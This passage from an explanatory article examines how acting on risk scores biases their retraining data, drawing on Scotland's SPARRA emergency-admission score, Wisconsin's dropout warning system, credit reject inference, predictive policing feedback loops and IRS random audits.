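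Where the two versions' predictions differed by more than ten percentage points, version 4's were closer to the observed outcomes. This does not make version 4 safer to use, because it was fitted to outcomes that practices may already have improved by acting on version 3.

Liley and colleagues considered asking practices to act on version 3 first and then on version 4, as in successive adjuvancy, but judged this impractical. They instead proposed giving doctors only the higher of the two scores. A patient who scores 50% on version 3 and 30% on version 4 would keep a score of 50%. A patient who scores 10% on version 3 and 25% on version 4 would get 25%, because version 4 may capture risk that version 3 does not.

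This slightly reduced the AUROC and worsened calibration. The higher of two imperfect estimates tends to be too high even if each is right on average. Suppose a patient's risk is 30% and each version is equally likely to be five points too high or too low, independently of the other. The higher score is then 35% three times out of four and averages 32.5%.

However, some of the predictions that look too high may be correct. The team measured calibration on patients whose doctors could see version 3. If those doctors prevented admissions, an accurate estimate of baseline risk would also look too high.

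Taking the higher score can still underestimate risk, although Liley and colleagues say it avoids this. It only guarantees that nobody's score falls below their version 3 score. If a group's baseline risk has risen from 30% to 50%, and extra care has halved it to 25%, version 3 gives 30% and version 4 gives 25%. The higher score is then 20 points below the baseline risk.

As a one-off fix, the proposal is sensible. Version 3 contains little of SPARRA's own influence, and drift seems to have been slow. The team trained a test model on data up to May 2014 and found that it predicted admissions just as well three years later. (Version 3 was in use throughout, so a steady effect on admissions would not have shown up.)

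Repeating the fix would be harder to defend. If version 5 also took the highest score so far, a patient's score could never fall below what version 3 would give, even if better treatment had made their condition much less dangerous. The upward bias would also grow. In the example above, the highest of three versions would average almost 34%. General practices have limited time, so patients whose scores were too high would take attention from others.

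It is unclear whether doctors have ever received the combined score. When the 2024 paper came out, the magazine Holyrood reported that Public Health Scotland would soon start promoting version 4. The Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, an undated web page by some of the developers, says version 4 will soon replace version 3 but does not mention taking the higher score. Public Health Scotland does not appear to have announced that version 4 is in use.

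### The methods side by side

| Method | What the team needs | Bias that remains | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting or simulation | Records of treatments and the reasons for them | Risk too low if doctors chose sicker patients for unrecorded reasons | Patients who miss out on treatment |
| Effect from a trial | Treatment records and a relevant trial | Risk too high or too low if treatment works differently in practice | Patients who get too much or too little treatment |
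| Treatment as a covariate | Treatment records | Usually leaves risk too low | High-risk patients who lose treatment |
| Doctors' intentions | Plans written before the score appears, plus treatments and reasons | Wrong if the plans already reflect the score or some care goes unrecorded | Doctors, who have to decide twice |
| Treatment by rule | Doctors who follow the rule | No current evidence on untreated patients above the threshold | Patients whom the rule does not suit |
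| Chance near the threshold | Random treatment or alerts for borderline patients | Wrong if treatment works differently at higher risk | Borderline patients, usually a little each |
| Successive adjuvancy | Every past version, and doctors who act on each in turn | Older scores do not follow drift | The health service and patients who get unnecessary care |
| Higher of two scores | Both versions | Too high where risk has fallen, and possibly too low where extra care hides a rise | Patients who get unnecessary care, and others who wait longer |

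## Public risk scores in credit, schools, policing and tax

Lenders, schools, police forces and tax offices also act on risk scores, and their actions can distort the next version's training data in two ways. An action can change the outcome, as it does in medicine. For example, a school tutors a pupil who seems likely to drop out, and the pupil graduates. An action can also determine whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a tax office never finds the errors in a return it did not audit.

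Researchers call this loss of outcomes the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* defines it as a situation in which the observed outcomes are themselves a consequence of earlier human decisions, and gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. If $S=1$ means that someone observed the outcome, a model fitted to the records estimates

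$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, S=1]$$

when the court wants to know $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ for everyone who comes before a judge.

The harm depends on what information the judges used. If they used only the recorded covariates, the estimate is right for every kind of defendant they sometimes release, and the records contain no outcomes for the kinds they never release. If they also used unrecorded information, such as whether a defendant had a steady job, the estimate can be wrong even where there are plenty of data. The same problem can arise when doctors choose whom to treat for unrecorded reasons.

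*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that when outcomes are recorded only for defendants whom judges release, standard corrections for an unrepresentative sample often fail, even if the records contain everything the judges knew. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, no reweighting of released defendants can make them represent that kind. Missing outcomes also make it hard to test a replacement for the current system because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the test data come from the system that people want to improve.

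The four cases below combine the two problems differently.

| Case | Does the action change the outcome? | Does it decide whether anyone sees the outcome? | What could serve as a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools: extra help | Perhaps slightly | No | Pupils or schools without the score |
| Credit: refusing a loan or raising its price | Yes, a higher price can cause default | Yes | Applicants accepted at random |
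| Policing: sending a patrol | Possibly, by deterring crime | Yes, for crimes that officers discover themselves | Patrols sent partly at random |
| Tax: auditing a return | No, the taxpayer has already filed it | Yes | Returns audited at random |

### Schools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled the risk of dropping out low, moderate or high. The state's education department ran it from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) explains that the department trained a new model for each grade every year, using the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. This was naive refitting. For example, the eighth-grade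 model for 2020–21 used pupils who had been in that grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and schools had been able to see scores for at least three of those five cohorts.

How much this biased the new models depends on how much the scores had changed graduation rates. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that effect by comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label, who were otherwise nearly alike. The department labelled a pupil high-risk if their score, plus a small margin for error, was below 78.5%. Among 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the on-time graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimated effect of a moderate label instead of a low one was an increase of 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero.

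A bias of about five points would be small compared with the errors DEWS already had. Its AUROC was 0.80, so it ranked pupils fairly well, but it greatly underestimated their chances of graduating. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, White pupils scored about 35% and non-White pupils about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would therefore have helped White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk. Removing the score's own influence from the training data would have done little to correct these errors.

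A holdout would probably have harmed few pupils. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, and DEWS labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk. If the department had withheld the scores of a random tenth of one grade, about 715 pupils would have missed a high-risk label. The label raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, so about 34 fewer pupils would have graduated on time, though the confidence interval runs from 83 fewer to 14 more. But the holdout would have achieved little, because the scores had so little influence on graduation for it to remove. Its first results would have arrived nearly five years after the pupils started eighth grade.

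The comparison at the cut-off measures the effect of a label on borderline pupils, not the effect of having a score at all. About a third of districts did not log in to see their scores in a typical year, but they are not a fair holdout because the districts that did log in tended to be larger and poorer, with lower graduation rates. A trial that the US Department of Education began in 2014 offers a fairer comparison. It randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to use an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report a small fall in chronic absence in those schools after a year, but no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades.

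Wisconsin could not have used treatment records to correct the data. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department did not tell schools how to respond to a high-risk pupil or systematically record what they did.

Pupils in a holdout would miss whatever help a label brings. But critics of DEWS have mostly objected to the score itself. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district. Among the 11% of pupils ranked at highest risk, 61% of those picked by the first model and 68% of those picked by the second graduated on time. Help that raises a pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points would therefore do about as much good whichever list a school used. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predicting by school or district "provides a much more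 actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". However, this approach overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools.

### Credit

A lender wants to know how likely an applicant is to default if it grants the loan. Lending has no equivalent of usual care, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. The terms of the loan also affect the risk. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank that charges a risky applicant a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to afford and so helps to cause the default. To measure risk without this effect, a lender has to accept some applicants at random and offer them all the same terms.

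Few lenders have published data from random acceptance. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and employed some of the researchers. Of 39,579 borrowers Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of 1,967 it accepted at random. If Monedo normally accepted about 30% of applicants, the middle of its usual range, these figures imply that about 78% of those it refused would have fallen behind.

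The usual alternative is reject inference, in which the lender guesses how refused applicants would have behaved and adds the guesses to the training data. The simplest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Hard cut-off augmentation scores refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones and counts those whose predicted risk is above a threshold as defaulters. Parcelling divides refused applicants into bands by score and assigns defaults at random within each band, usually at a higher rate than among accepted borrowers with similar scores.

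Kozodoi and colleagues proposed a more cautious method called bias-aware self-learning:

1. Set aside the refused applicants who are least like accepted borrowers, since any guess about them would be unreliable, and those who are most like them, since they add little.
2. Train a simple model on accepted borrowers and use it to score a random sample of the remaining refused applicants.
3. Keep only the most confident guesses, and add more defaulters than good payers, because refused applicants are riskier on average.
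4. Train a more powerful model on the enlarged data, and repeat until it stops improving.

They tested the methods on the borrowers accepted at random. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender accepted only the best-scoring applicants, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUROC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
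| Count them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight the accepted borrowers | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely improved on ignoring the refused applicants, and the crudest did much worse. The best method reduced the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. In a simulation where the team knew every applicant's true outcome, that method recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to selective labels.

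Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants was more useful for testing a score than for training one. When the team tested a score only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUROC was typically off by 0.12. They cut the error to 0.01 by including refused applicants, assigning each a random outcome based on the probability from an existing score, and averaging the results over many repetitions. The method works less well when staff overrule the score for unrecorded reasons, but in simulations it still did better than testing on accepted borrowers alone.

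The random sample was therefore useful mainly for checking which guesses to trust. Kozodoi and colleagues call it a holdout, but they used it only as a test set. Its 1,967 borrowers would have been a small sample for training a model with 2,409 covariates.

Random acceptance costs the lender money through bad loans. For illustration, the team assumed an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, it loses an average of about $80 on each loan to a randomly chosen applicant, or nearly $160,000 on 1,967 loans. Some borrowers are harmed too. About a third of the people accepted at random repaid their loans, but the rest could not keep up with their debt, so consumer regulators might object as strongly as shareholders. Reject inference avoids these losses but requires the lender to keep data about people it turned away, which Kozodoi and colleagues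 recognise as a privacy problem.

### Policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers. Some of those records come from residents' reports, and others from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Officers will discover more crimes in areas with more patrols, and software that counts these discoveries as evidence of a higher crime rate will suggest sending still more patrols there.

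*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of red balls for area A and black balls for area B. The mix of balls represents the software's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day the police draw a ball, send an officer to the matching area, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

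When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random mix that depends on the balls it started with and the luck of the early draws, rather than at half and half. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final mix is equally likely.

When the rates differ at all, the result is worse. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the chances of discovering a crime on a visit. The chance that the next new ball is for area B is

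$$\frac{n_B\lambda_B}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}$$

Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. When half the balls in the urn are B's, B gets 52.4% of new balls. Once B has 60% of the balls, it gets 62.3% of new ones. B's share of new balls is always larger than its share of the urn, so in the long run the police send every patrol to B. If the aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, the correct split is 47.6% to A and 52.4% to B.

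The cause is that the software counts crimes without allowing for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the discoveries before the software sees them. If the police go to area A on 90% of days, they discard 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. In general, if $p$ is the chance of visiting A, the chances of adding a ball for each area become

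$$p\,\lambda_A(1-p) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p$$

These are in the same ratio as the crime rates, so the urn settles at the correct split. Keeping every discovery but weighting it less where patrols are frequent would have the same effect and waste less data.

The team tested this with drug crime figures from Oakland, California. Two neighbourhoods had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should get 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn model gave it all of them, while the corrected one settled near the right share. The team also used the same data to simulate a year of PredPol, a commercial system. Its uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run. The corrected ones were still noisy but stayed around the right ratio.

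Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem considerably. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting rates differ. Without that assumption, their correction might not work either. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, fewer crimes will occur where the police go most often, and the records will understate the risk there.

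The correction requires police to send some patrols to low-scoring areas, with a known probability. These patrols serve as a holdout. If police always went to the highest-scoring area, they would have no discoveries from anywhere else to keep or reweight. Residents of high-scoring areas might object to losing a patrol that would have protected them, and residents of low-scoring areas might object to more frequent stops and searches.

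### Tax

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already trains a risk score on randomly chosen cases, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Each year the National Research Program audits about 15,000 returns chosen at random within groups defined by income and tax credits. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report, and to train a score called DIF, which helps to choose returns for ordinary audits. It does not use the results of those audits to train DIF.

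Refitting a tax risk score on random research audits closely resembles refitting on a holdout population, except that the randomly chosen taxpayers are audited, while holdout patients get no intervention based on the score. Research audits check nearly every line of the return, while ordinary audits look only at particular issues.

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to test whether the same audits could both raise money and measure unreported tax. They treated the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and used each selection method to pick 600 returns a year. After two years of random selection, each method used the results of its own earlier audits to predict which returns would have the most unreported tax.

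One method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted unreported tax, gives the higher groups a larger chance of an audit, and chooses at random within each group. It then estimates total unreported tax by inverse-probability weighting, the principle the policing correction also relies on. Suppose an office audits 50 of 100 high-risk returns and finds $2,000 in each, and audits 18 of 900 low-risk returns and finds $100 in each. Each high-risk audit counts twice and each low-risk audit 50 times, so the estimated total is $200,000 plus $90,000, which is $290,000, or $290 per return. The plain average of the 68 audits would be about $1,500.

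In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of unreported tax, and spread is how much that estimate varied between repetitions.

| How the method chose returns | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
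| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions, and refitting on the results, found the most tax, although the differences between the three targeted methods were within the margin of error. This naive refitting did not ruin the score the way it can in medicine. An audit reveals what is wrong with a return but does not change it, and these methods chose returns using only the recorded covariates, so the results were correct for the kinds of return that were audited. The method did damage the estimate for the whole population, which was wrong by 16.4%.

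Henderson and colleagues think this approach may have worked partly because its predictions were imprecise, so it still audited a wide variety of returns. They warn that this might not be enough in a larger population. The simulation also started with two years of random audits, which a tax office that had never done any would not have.

In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, suggested that the agency use more audit results in its models. Henderson's team found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved predictions. But to get an unbiased estimate of unreported tax as well, the IRS needs to know each return's chance of being selected for audit.

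FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the IRS has piloted AI models to select its research sample, and that the GAO, Congress's audit office, found their documentation incomplete. This gap may matter more than it seems, because nobody can weight the results correctly unless the selection probabilities can be reconstructed later. Outsiders would struggle to check this, since GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive for public reporting or exempt from it as research.

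Random audits cost the government the money that targeted audits would have found, and they put honest taxpayers through an intrusive check. At the rates in the table, about 8,000 of 15,000 random audits would find less than $200, compared with about 5,700 if the IRS used adaptive bin sampling. Critics have long objected to this burden, and Henderson's team reports pressure to shrink the sample further.

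Staff cuts have made random research audits harder for the IRS to carry out, because each one takes up a larger share of the remaining staff's time. According to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026), the IRS lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. It started about 30% fewer audits of individuals, and audit revenue fell from roughly $10 billion to $6.5 billion.

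### When random selection imposes a burden

In a clinical holdout, the people the score would have flagged have the most to lose. Random tax audits instead burden people the score would have spared, while a tax evader benefits if he escapes an audit because the inspector was busy with a randomly selected return.

A clinic that holds out more high-risk patients gets better data but leaves those patients worse off. A tax office doesn't face this conflict, because auditing more high-risk returns raises more money and spares more honest taxpayers. It can therefore favor high-risk returns in its sample, as long as every return has some chance of selection. In Henderson's simulation, the methods that found more unpaid tax also chose taxpayers with higher incomes, so replacing random audits with weighted ones would move some of the burden away from poorer people.

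Patients could reasonably be allowed to opt out of a holdout, but if a tax office let people opt out of random audits, many of those with something to hide would do so. The sample therefore has to be compulsory, and the main protections are to keep it small and to make each audit no more intrusive than the estimate requires.

Bail and credit do not fit either pattern neatly. If a court releases a randomly chosen defendant whom a judge would have detained, the defendant benefits and other people bear the risk. A randomly granted loan helps an applicant who can repay it and harms one who cannot, and the lender cannot tell them apart in advance.
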